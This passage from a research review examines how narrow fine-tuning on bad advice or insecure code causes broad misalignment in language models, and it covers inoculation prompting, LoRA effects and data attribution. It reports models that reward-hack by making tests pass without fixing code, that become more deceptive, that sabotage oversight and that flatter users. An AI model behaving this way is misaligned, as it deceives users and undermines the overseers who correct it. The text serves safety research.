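| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
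| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

The most explicitly harmful dataset caused less than a third as much misalignment as bad medical advice, so more explicit harm does not always produce more spillover. These are single-seed results, and four datasets are too few to show what determines the rate.

### Which examples matter most

Even within one dataset, some examples have much more influence than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied three datasets of bad advice, on cars, careers and education. They estimated the influence of each example with data attribution, which predicts how a model's behavior would change if an example counted for slightly more in training. The standard formula is

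influence of example m = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_m(θ*),

where φ is the behavior of interest, ℓ_m is the loss on the example, θ* stands for the trained weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. An example has a large positive influence on misalignment if lowering its loss would also make the model more misaligned. Computing H exactly is too expensive for a language model, so Paulo and colleagues used approximations and checked the predictions by retraining, with twelve runs for each selection of data.

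Training on the full set of bad career advice gave a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The contrast was greater when training on only 5% of the bad data, where one subset gave a rate of up to 60% and another gave only 20%.

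It also makes little sense to give each example a share of the effect, because a random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. If we measured each example's contribution by removing it, most contributions would be close to zero, because the rest of the data would have the same effect. Contributions measured by training on small subsets would add up to many times the total effect.

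Paulo and colleagues compared their influence scores with those of WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. WildGuard also identified consequential examples, though usually less well. How harmful an example looks therefore partly indicates how consequential it is within a dataset, even if it does not explain the order of the four datasets above. The influence scores worked best in the model that had produced them, so an example's influence depends partly on the model, and a list of "the worst examples" for one model may not apply to another.

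Gradients can also link insecure code to harmful answers unrelated to code. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied models already misaligned by insecure code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples with those of the models' own harmful answers. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure example's gradient was more similar to those of the harmful answers 60% of the time in a Qwen model and 87% of the time in a Mistral model, compared with 50% by chance. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of apparent intention because, unlike Nadaf's first-step comparison, it changed the code itself and used models that were already misaligned.

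Selecting influential examples does not isolate a pathway either. A bad answer may be influential because it shifts the persona, because it weakens refusals, or because the model learns more from it in general. Training on the least influential 20% lowered misalignment within the training subject too, from about 95% to just under 80%, so weaker learning of the narrow task probably explains part of the difference in spillover. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by computing a second influence score with the persona coordinate as φ, then choosing two subsets that should shift the persona by different amounts but teach the narrow task equally well.

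### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting also leaves the replies alone, but it adds an instruction that is present only during training. It has three steps:

1. Write an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior.
2. Add it to the training prompts and fine-tune on the original replies.
3. Remove the instruction before testing or using the model.

Two groups proposed the method in 2025, in papers with the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a short system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, during training. In one demonstration, every training reply was in Spanish and capital letters. After training with a system prompt stating that the model always speaks Spanish, the model wrote in capitals but still answered in English.

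In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four kinds of flawed data, which taught models to cheat on coding tests, rely on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agree with users' wrong answers to math problems, and write toxic replies. For the coding data, one instruction told the model to write code that passes the given test case but fails on all other inputs. After training with such instructions, models cheated less and wrote correct solutions more often than models trained without them.

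In the math experiment, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if..." made the instruction much less effective. Inoculation may suppress a bad behavior without producing the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, which used a rebuilt version of this kind of math test, reports that inoculation rarely led models to correct the user's mistake.

Drake and Eberstadt applied inoculation to emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B. Their added text described the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested, so the setup is close to the educational control. Inoculation reduced the misalignment rate from 4.75% to 0.0%. In runs with two more seeds, the rate fell from 5.1% and 5.5% to zero, with 800 answers per inoculated run. The shift along the persona direction also fell almost to zero.

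Inoculation evidently affected more than the persona, because it also changed the trained behavior. Without the added text at test time, about 10% of the model's coherent code was insecure, down from about 28%. The share of its answers that were coherent code rose from 65% to 87%, so the model had not lost its ability to write code.

### Why asking for bad behavior might prevent it

The original theory, according to a project contributor in a forum discussion of the method, was that the instruction makes the bad behavior a form of obedience, so the model learns to misbehave when asked and remains well behaved otherwise. The contributor proposed instead that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the behavior shown in the training examples, so training on them does not strengthen a bad persona.

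Another possible explanation is that the instruction makes the bad replies more probable from the start, so training has less loss to remove and puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. This would explain why instructions that bring out the behavior more strongly before training also tend to protect better. In the four cases they could measure, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction brought out the behavior before training and how well it protected.

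Drake and Eberstadt's version of the loss explanation involves the persona directly. They measured how the loss changes when the activations of the model before fine-tuning move along the misaligned persona direction. The slope was −0.52 for insecure code, −0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction. Moving toward the misaligned persona therefore makes insecure code easier to predict, so training can take a shortcut and lower the loss by shifting the model toward that persona. They argue that inoculation removes the shortcut, because a prompt that requests insecure code already explains why the code is insecure, without the need for a malicious author. If so, inoculation works by weakening the effect of the data on the mediator.

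The best instruction may also depend on the training method. Alex Mallen, one of Wichers's co-authors, notes that general instructions work well in on-policy reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning seems to need instructions specific to the misbehavior. A possible reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its answers in response to the instruction, so they naturally match it. A fixed dataset may contain a kind of misbehavior that a general instruction does not lead the model to expect.

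### Tying the behavior to the prompt

Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that part of the protection may not depend on what the instruction means. If the same sentence appears in every training example, the model can learn to show the trained behavior mainly when that sentence is present. Removing the sentence at test time then weakens the behavior. This effect, which they call conditionalization, can suppress good traits as well as bad ones.

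They tested the idea in seven setups from earlier work on inoculation, using irrelevant training prompts such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In each of the three setups based on bad medical advice, insecure code or reward hacking, some irrelevant prompts moderately reduced emergent misalignment. With insecure code, just training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another lowered the misalignment rate.

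The size of this effect varies widely. In the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts strengthened the traits outside the training subject. Wichers and colleagues had also tried unrelated instructions, such as one not to write code in C#, and found they worked much worse than real inoculation. Riché and Warncke used only one seed for each condition, so their individual results are uncertain. They think inoculation mainly acts on the unwanted trait when it works well, and they do not claim that conditionalization explains everything.

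To test how much conditionalization contributes, they replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with up to thousands of paraphrases, which keep the meaning but remove the repeated wording. In one setup, the training replies were both French and playful, and a fixed prompt asking for playfulness suppressed both traits. Paraphrasing the prompt restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. But paraphrasing also eliminated the protection against emergent misalignment from insecure code and removed most of it in the reward-hacking setup.

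The test does not give a clean estimate, because paraphrasing might also weaken genuine inoculation. Even without that problem, the estimate may depend on which comparison is used. Suppose fine-tuning on bad data gives the following invented misalignment rates.

| Training prompt | Varied wording | Fixed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 20% | 12% |
| Asks for the bad behavior | 6% | 2% |

A fixed inoculation prompt lowers the rate by 18 points compared with varied irrelevant prompts. Keeping the wording fixed accounts for 8 of those points if the prompt is irrelevant, but only 4 if it asks for the bad behavior. Conditionalization therefore accounts for 44% or 22% of the reduction, depending on which change we make first. Varied wording may not remove conditionalization completely, since a model can also tie its behavior to the markers that surround any system prompt.

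Riché and Warncke also point out that a prompt asking for exactly what the dataset teaches, such as insecure code, can make the replies so probable that the model has little left to learn. In their insecure-code experiment, this kind of prompt worked, while one describing general malice did not. The reduction could then resemble the effect of less training. Either reduced learning or conditionalization could help explain why insecure coding also fell in Drake and Eberstadt's inoculated model.

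*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* gives evidence that the prompt's meaning also matters. In three 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts containing a request for the bad trait protected better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, which would not be expected if the models had only learned to misbehave when given that prompt.

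### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the training prompt with a set of LoRA weights, called an adapter. They train this adapter on separate data that show only the unwanted trait. They then attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the main dataset. Afterward, they discard the first adapter and keep the second. The model already shows the trait during the main training, so there is less pressure on the second adapter to learn it.

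The controls help separate the explanations. Replacing the first adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave no protection. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait gave some, but significantly less than one trained on the right trait, so most of the protection depends on supplying the particular trait. Riché and colleagues suggest that the unrelated adapter's effect may be conditionalization on the adapter itself. The protection also does not require an explanation of why the bad replies are acceptable, because the adapter contains none.

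Adapters also prevented safety-trained models from learning hate speech from the data, which prompt inoculation failed to do. These models refuse to write hate speech even when a system prompt asks for it, so the result fits the view that inoculation works by making the bad replies more probable during training.

Across nine setups, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted traits than prompt inoculation did. Versions that adjusted the adapter's strength during training kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The confidence intervals were wide, so it is unclear how much better adapters are overall. In three setups designed to test whether misbehavior returned under a trigger, the basic adapter added no new triggers, while prompt inoculation added several.

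### Edits that could isolate one path

Few of these edits come close to meeting the isolation condition that a separable effect requires.

| Edit | What changes besides the persona |
|---|---|
| New purpose, same code | possibly refusals, and when the model writes insecure code |
| Good replies to the same prompts | the narrow skill, and possibly tone and difficulty |
| New topic or task | the skill, and its similarity to the test questions |
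| Selected examples | how well the model learns the narrow task |
| Inoculation prompt | the amount left to learn, and the match between training and test prompts |

Keeping the code identical and changing only its stated purpose is the best candidate, but it needs more controls than the original comparison had. The educational request adds a recurring idea to the training prompts, so the model might associate its misbehavior with that idea. Researchers could add an irrelevant reason of similar length to the ordinary requests, such as the name of the project the code is for, and vary the wording of both kinds of reason.

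Researchers would also need to check that the two versions of the training data teach the same skill. Each model should write code both with and without the educational request, because a model that writes insecure code only on request may know as much about vulnerabilities as one that writes it unprompted. If the models are equally good at writing insecure code on request but differ in how often they write it unprompted, the purpose stated in the training data has affected when the models use the skill. Researchers would then have to show that this change does not affect the test answers except through the persona.

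Researchers would also have to check that the code alone does not shift the persona, as with any split of the exposure. Drake and Eberstadt found a near-zero shift under inoculation, which is encouraging, but the result comes from one model family and depends on how they measured the persona. If the educational version did shift the persona, the difference between the insecure and educational runs would leave out part of the mediated effect. If the stated purpose also changed refusals directly, the difference would include some of the direct effect, and the two errors could partly cancel.

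## Changing the training method while keeping the data fixed

Strictly, a "training objective" is only the loss, but people often use the term for everything about a fine-tune except its data. This includes the loss, whether the replies come from a fixed file or from the model itself, which weights may change, and how long and how fast training runs. An experimenter can vary each of these separately, and their effects on spillover differ a great deal.

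### Changing only the loss

Askin and colleagues compared losses on the same text. They fine-tuned a teacher model to be misaligned on one kind of request, then had it answer harmless prompts and filtered out any misaligned replies. A student, which started from the original aligned model, trained on what was left. In supervised fine-tuning, the student minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss on the teacher's words. In off-policy distillation, it reads the same replies but learns to match its own probabilities for every possible next token, π_S, to the teacher's, π_T:

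L = Σ KL(π_T(· | x_1 … x_(i−1)) ‖ π_S(· | x_1 … x_(i−1))),

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the teachers' misalignment rate averaged 83.3%, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The students reached 57.6% with supervised fine-tuning and 71.5% with distillation. Both methods used the same text, so the 13.9-point gap comes from the loss, apart from any effect of the learning rate, which the researchers tuned separately for each method. When the prompts were math problems, the students reached only about 26% with supervised fine-tuning and 30% with distillation. The loss therefore made less difference on math, and the choice of prompts had a larger effect than the loss.

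### LoRA and full fine-tuning on insecure code

The largest known effect of method on spillover comes from changing which weights may move. In LoRA, the addition to each weight matrix W is the scaled product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/√r) BA.

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α is a constant. A low rank limits the changes training can make.

Drake and Eberstadt used a rank of 32 in their main comparison on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Both methods used one pass through 6,000 examples, in batches of eight. They then sampled 100 answers from each trained model to each of the eight questions from the original study. Pooling four seeds gives 3,200 answers per cell.

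| Training method | Insecure code | Secure code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 3.41% | 0.09% | 3.31 points |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.34% | 0.19% | 0.16 points |

The differences come from unrounded rates. The 95% confidence interval is 0.84 to 6.28 points for LoRA and −0.06 to 0.47 for full fine-tuning. The base model, which had no instruction tuning, showed the same pattern, with differences of 1.41 points for LoRA and −0.03 for full fine-tuning.

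The data-by-method interaction is 3.31 − 0.16 = 3.15 points. Nearly all of the harm from insecure code therefore depended on training with LoRA.

The size of the interaction is uncertain because it varies so much between runs. Drake and Eberstadt trained five seeds, and the misalignment rates after LoRA on insecure code were 4.75%, 5.12%, 5.50%, 2.88% and 0.12%. The last rate equals that of its secure-code control. If each seed counts as one unit, the interaction ranges from 0 to 5.25 points, with a mean of 3.45 and a standard error of about 1.

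The failed seed's activations moved 6.6 units along the persona direction, close to the five-seed average of 7.9, while its secure-code control moved 2.0. Yet the failed seed showed no extra misalignment. One run proves little, but this result suggests that movement along this direction is not enough to determine the outcome.

The two methods also differed in learning rate, software and hardware. To check whether these differences mattered, Drake and Eberstadt ran LoRA through the full fine-tuning script at the same learning rate. LoRA's misalignment rate was 3.50%, compared with 0.12% for full fine-tuning with the same seed.

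Fully fine-tuned models may also show less misalignment because they tend to answer in code. In one run, 702 of the 800 answers were code, which left few that could count as misaligned. Halving the learning rate produced 429 coherent prose answers, of which 7 (1.6%) were misaligned, compared with 6.6% for rank-32 LoRA. Answering in code therefore masks some misalignment, but it does not explain most of the gap. The secure-code control at the lower rate gave only one misaligned answer, so full fine-tuning on insecure code may still have a small effect.

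### Dividing the interaction

Going from full fine-tuning on secure code to LoRA on insecure code raises the misalignment rate by 3.22 points. The share of that increase attributed to the data or to the method depends on which one is changed first.

| Order of changes | Credited to data | Credited to method |
|---|---|---|
| Data, then method | 0.16 | 3.06 |
| Method, then data | 3.31 | −0.09 |
| Average of the two | 1.73 | 1.48 |

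The data's share is 5% in one order and 103% in the other. Both orders use the same four rates, so no further experiment could show which is right.

The last row is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. With two factors, each one's share is its separate effect plus half of the interaction. Here the data's share is 54% and the method's is 46%. The shares always add up to the total and treat both factors alike, but splitting the interaction equally is still a convention.

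The result also depends on which starting and ending points are compared. The total change from LoRA on secure code to full fine-tuning on insecure code is only 0.25 points. The Shapley values are 1.73 points for the data and −1.48 for the method, or about 690% and −590% of the total.

Each factor's share even depends on how finely we list the factors. If an effect appears only with insecure code, a LoRA adapter and a particular learning rate, and we count these as three factors, each gets a third of the effect. If we combine the adapter and the learning rate into one factor called "method", the data's share rises to a half, although the results of the runs are unchanged. A table of the underlying rates avoids these choices.

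### Rank, learning rate and how far training goes

"LoRA" is too broad a label to treat as a single exposure. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, Drake and Eberstadt found misalignment rates of 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, so higher ranks appeared safer. They then repeated ranks 1 and 64 at other learning rates, with one seed per setting. The table lists these runs by final training loss.

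| Rank | Learning rate | Final loss | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Raising the rank from 1 to 64 lowers the overall rate by 9.1 points at the middle learning rate but raises it by 5.1 points at the lowest, where the rank-1 adapter had learned nothing. The effect of rank therefore depends on the learning rate. Among prose answers, misalignment rises and then falls as the adapter fits the data more closely, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the results to how far training went, not to rank alone.

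However, fit cannot explain the contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The main full fine-tuning run had a misalignment rate of 0.12%, although its final loss of about 0.20 was close to that of the rank-1 adapter with the 10.4% misalignment rate. At a lower learning rate, full fine-tuning reached a loss of 0.159, about the same as LoRA in the matched script, and 6 of its 800 answers were misaligned.

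Drake and Eberstadt argue that a small adapter cannot easily build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training changes the model's persona instead. With more capacity, the model can learn the narrow skill directly. They support this by showing that moving the fully fine-tuned model along the persona direction hardly changes its training loss. They also rule out the size of the weight change as the explanation. When they penalized full fine-tuning for moving away from the starting weights, the model stopped writing insecure code, but its misalignment rate never rose above 1.12%.

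The account is incomplete even within one model family. The 14- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, so limited capacity alone is not enough. The persona coordinate also doesn't seem to explain the whole contrast, since pushing full fine-tuning toward the persona during training did not produce misalignment.

### Data that spill over under either method

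Training on bad medical advice, by contrast, led to misalignment rates of 25.1% with LoRA and 22.1% with full fine-tuning in single-seed runs on the same 32-billion-parameter model. Training on good medical advice led to rates of 0.25% and 1.0%. The effect of the bad advice is therefore 24.9 percentage points under LoRA and 21.1 under full fine-tuning.

The interaction is 3.7 points, slightly larger than for insecure code, but it is only 15% of the LoRA effect, compared with 95% for insecure code. The Shapley share of the training method falls from 46% to about 5%, so the finding that the method explains roughly half of emergent misalignment for insecure code does not hold for this dataset.

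Drake and Eberstadt suggest that learning to give bad medical advice already brings a model close to general misalignment, so it can't easily learn a narrower solution. On their account, learning to write insecure code leaves a model further from general misalignment, and causes it only when the training method makes a narrow solution hard to learn. They note that their direct measure of this distance is weak, but they correctly predicted from the idea, before running the experiment, that bad medical advice would also cause general misalignment under LoRA.

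### One line for many training settings

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested method more broadly in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They fine-tuned five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. Across runs, they varied the learning rate, LoRA rank, number of examples, length of training and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). A judge then measured the share of unsafe answers in the training subject and in others, such as cooking and home repair.

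The unsafe rates inside and outside the training subject were closely related on the probit scale. This scale replaces a proportion p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard normal curve that has a proportion p of the area to its left. It turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. The relationship was approximately a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in).

For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repair, spillover rose with how well the model learned the training task. A single line fitted the runs of all five models with an R² of 0.97, and most training settings only moved a model along this line. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slopes for LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13, and changing the weight decay made no larger difference. A developer who used these settings to reduce spillover would therefore mostly make the model learn the training task less well.

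Predictions for a new model are less precise than the fitted line suggests. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted lines to four models and used those lines to predict results for the fifth. For unsafe advice, the median R² was 0.67 and the typical error was about 10 percentage points. In 7 of the 50 tests, the line predicted worse than guessing the new model's average every time.

Changing which layers could learn had a much larger effect. The researchers trained only three consecutive layers at a time. For medical advice and home repair, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the bottom three layers, which process the text first, and 0.37 when they trained the top three. Suppose that in both cases 20% of home-repair answers are unsafe when 50% of medical answers are. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to about 42% with the bottom layers and 32% with the top ones.

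The slopes were lower for the top layers in all ten pairs of training and test subjects. But sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, spread almost equally whichever layers learned it. The slope also fell with depth when the task was answering factual questions about a passage, which involves no obvious change of character. The choice of layers may therefore affect how far learning transfers in general, rather than affecting the persona in particular.

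### Is in-domain learning a mediator?

The in-domain rate is measured on the finished model. A model answers a question about home repair without first answering one about medicine, so its medical answers cannot cause the others. The in-domain rate is at most a marker of something that happened during training, so the straight line does not establish that training causes spillover through in-domain learning.

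A simple model shows how the line could arise. Let S be the strength of some internal change, and suppose that it affects both rates:

Φ⁻¹(p_in) = a_in + b_in S

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = a_out + b_out S.

Eliminating S gives a straight line with slope b_out/b_in. Any setting that changes only S moves the model along this line. S could be the persona shift, a general loss of caution, or a tendency to give confident, careless advice. The line fits all three equally well, so it is not evidence for any one mediator.

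The layer experiments show that in-domain learning does not mediate the whole effect of the training method on spillover. If it did, models with the same in-domain rate would have the same spillover, whichever layers were trained. Mukherjee and colleagues paired runs that trained the bottom layers with runs that trained the top layers, matching their in-domain rates to within two percentage points. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the top layers gave less spillover by a median of only 2 points, but many of those models had learned little. When at least half of the in-domain answers were unsafe in both runs, the median difference was 28 points, and training the top layers gave less spillover in 94% of comparisons.

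This resembles a controlled direct effect, in which the layers change while in-domain learning stays the same, but it is not quite one because nobody set the in-domain rate. Matched runs could have different learning rates, and matching on something measured after training can introduce the same confounding that affects any observed mediator. Confounding would have to be large to account for a 28-point difference, but the exact size of that difference is not a reliable estimate of the direct effect.

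### Why the two studies disagree about LoRA

Drake and Eberstadt found a tenfold difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning, while Mukherjee and colleagues found almost none. Much of the disagreement comes from the data. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only on bad advice, and Drake and Eberstadt also found similar rates for both methods when they trained on bad medical advice.

Model size may also matter. The largest model in the probit study had 14 billion parameters, and insecure code had little effect at that size in Drake and Eberstadt's rank series. Repeating the probit study on insecure code with the same models might therefore produce too little spillover to compare.

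The studies also report different quantities. Two methods can share a slope and still end at different points on the line, so similar slopes do not imply similar misalignment rates. Unsafe advice about home repair is also milder than the answers that count as misaligned in the original test. When Mukherjee and colleagues applied the original scoring rules to about 547,000 of their medical and home-repair answers, the share that counted as harmful fell from 25.4% to 4.3%. The lines remained roughly straight, and the bottom layers still had the steeper slope.

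### Stopping early

The length of training is the easiest part of the method to change. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure and secure code, all with rank-32 LoRA and two seeds each. They saved the models every few steps and tested them on 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment.

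Only seven combinations of model and seed became significantly more misaligned on insecure code than on secure code. In each, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint without a significant difference. By then, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding skill they would eventually have. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% with one seed and 100% with the other after 8 of 40 steps. The lowest figure was 75%, for one seed of Qwen3-235B.

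If a model learns the narrow skill before it becomes misaligned, the amount of skill cannot determine the spillover. However, a skill measure near its maximum may miss further learning. Finding no significant difference also does not show that a checkpoint is safe, and choosing the latest checkpoint without one favors checkpoints where the difference looks small by chance.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide the checkpoints this method needs, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of the default. The gap in alignment score between the insecure and secure models shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task.

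Early stopping worked much less well on bad medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and stopping early could not prevent this in any of them while keeping 90% of the skill. This agrees with the probit study, where longer training on bad advice moved models along the same line. Some of the overlap is built into the test, because several of the sentences concern harm and human safety, which reckless medical advice directly affects.

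The code results also seem to conflict with those of Drake and Eberstadt, whose most thoroughly trained adapters were among the least misaligned. Both sets of results could be right if misalignment rises and then falls over a long enough run, and the shorter runs ended before the fall. Testing this would require following one LoRA run well past the point where misalignment first appears. Full fine-tuning showed no such rise in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, where the misalignment rate stayed at or below 0.75% at all eight checkpoints.

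### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the loss and the source of the replies at the same time. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with reinforcement learning on prompts about code, health, law and car maintenance. They used one grader that rewarded inaccurate answers and, as a control with the same prompts and algorithm, another that rewarded accurate answers. Rewarding inaccuracy made the models increasingly misaligned in many of these subjects.

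The models also became less coherent as training went on, so Wang and colleagues reported the latest checkpoint at which less than 5% of answers were incoherent. Training length can therefore differ between runs, and comparisons between subjects or starting models reflect this difference as well as the reward.

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model the wording and tone of thousands of complete bad answers, whereas a reward is a single number. Because training with such a reward can also produce broad misalignment, Wang and colleagues infer that the misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. The models' written reasoning gives some support for this, since it referred more often to characters other than ChatGPT, including a "bad boy persona", after training on inaccurate advice. However, the model also gets information from the wording and tone of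 the answers it writes for the grader.

A replay experiment could measure how much those answers matter. Researchers would save every answer and reward from a reinforcement learning run on one starting model, then train a second starting model on them in the same order. They would also train a separate copy of the second model in the ordinary way, on its own answers. The difference between the two copies would show the effect of a model generating its own training data, with the algorithm and prompts unchanged. The replay might be unstable if the second model assigned very low probability to the saved answers.

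Developers rarely reward bad answers on purpose. A more realistic danger is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, for example by making tests pass without fixing the code. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found no broad misalignment, but the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Mukherjee and colleagues, however, cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that reward hacking can cause broad misalignment.

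Deleting the visible reward hacks from the training data may not be enough to prevent later misalignment. Askin and colleagues describe earlier work on a production training pipeline in which filtering out the episodes with reward hacking did not remove the misalignment. Their own student models also became misaligned when trained on text from which a filter had removed every misaligned reply it detected.

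## Changing the model that the fine-tune starts from

The same dataset and method can cause different amounts of spillover in different starting models. In their probit study, Mukherjee and colleagues trained five models on advice about extreme sports and tested them on medicine. The slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four. Suppose 20% of a model's medical answers are unsafe when half of its sports answers are. If the sports rate rose to 84%, the medical rate would rise to about 25% in OLMo-3 and to 33–43% in the others. But these models also differ in architecture and pretraining data, so the comparison cannot show whether the prior persona is responsible.

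### A difference between two differences

Let Y_p(1) be the misalignment rate after training starting model p on bad data, and Y_p(0) the rate after training it on matched control data. The prior persona's moderating effect is the effect of the data in model p minus their effect in another starting model, q:

{E[Y_p(1)] − E[Y_p(0)]} − {E[Y_q(1)] − E[Y_q(0)]}.

The control terms remove any gap that the models would have shown without the bad data.

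A prior persona can moderate the path through the persona shift by changing how far training shifts the persona, how strongly a given shift affects behavior, or both. Suppose bad data activate a misaligned persona in an extra 50% of runs from model p, and an active persona raises the misalignment rate by 40 points. If we ignore other paths, the data effect is 20 points. If the figures for model q are 25% and 20 points, its data effect is 5 points. The smaller shift accounts for 10 points of the 15-point difference if we change it first and 5 if we change it second, so this division also depends on the order.

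The second way is plausible because models differ in how they respond to the same persona. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute at a time in a prompt describing a person, such as their tolerance for risk, and measured the change in the model's answers. They tested seven pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after training. Depending on the pair, training multiplied the average size of these effects by 0.76 to 4.96. In 40 of 42 cases, the pattern of changes from one pair, adjusted only in overall strength, predicted another pair's changes less accurately than a single multiplier for all attributes. These effects came from prompts about human traits, not from fine-tuning, but they suggest that researchers need to measure sensitivity separately in each starting model.

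### With and without refusal training

The helpful-only o3-mini, which OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes as having no refusal training, showed more spillover than the ordinary o3-mini. The two versions of GPT-4o showed no such gap.

The starting models differed in more than refusal training. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI made the helpful-only GPT-4o by removing safety-related queries and refusals from its training data, then training it against a reward model to answer every query. This gave it more training in complying as well as less in refusing. The helpful-only o3-mini still refused in some subjects, so the difference in refusals was also only partial.

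The starting scores differed as well. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the helpful-only GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7%, mostly from a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. If the ordinary model started at zero and both ended at the same score, the harmful data would have raised the helpful-only model's score by 7 points less. A better baseline for each would be the same model fine-tuned on correct answers.

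For o3-mini, the gap could also come from the different answers that the two models wrote and learned from during training.

### Pretraining on text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the prior much earlier, during pretraining. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents in which AIs behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then gave the models two sets of questions, each question offering one aligned and one misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set but not those in the second.

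| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same instruction and safety training. When a prompt afterward asked for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the first set, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary pretraining. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one, even though its prior was worse before safety training.

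These differences gave no consistent protection against harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues trained each model on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and all four became broadly misaligned on the open-ended questions from the original study. No type of pretraining did consistently better than the others.

Whether this means that the prior had no moderating effect depends on the test. If all four models started near zero on the open-ended questions, similar final rates would imply that the data had similar effects on them. But if models that started at 9% and 34% on the two-option questions ended at the same rate, the data would have had a larger effect on the model that had behaved better before fine-tuning.

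The starting models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs also had average scores 2 to 4 points lower on capability tests. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat the runs with different seeds to see how much the results vary by chance.

### Training a character first

Character training changes the prior at much lower cost. *Context Awareness* describes an experiment with models that had gone through a two-stage version. In the first stage, a developer writes a constitution, a list of traits with questions that call for them, and trains the model to prefer replies that fit it. In the second, the model trains on its own written reflections under the same constitution. The experiment used eleven characters, including goodness, humor, sarcasm and one that was deliberately misaligned.

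After fine-tuning on three kinds of bad advice, 7.0% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B without character training scored 30 or lower for alignment. Every character-trained model had a lower rate, including those with the humor (4.4%), sarcasm (5.3%) and even misaligned (6.0%) characters. The character-trained models had average alignment scores between 84.6 and 85.8, compared with 80.0 for the model without character training.

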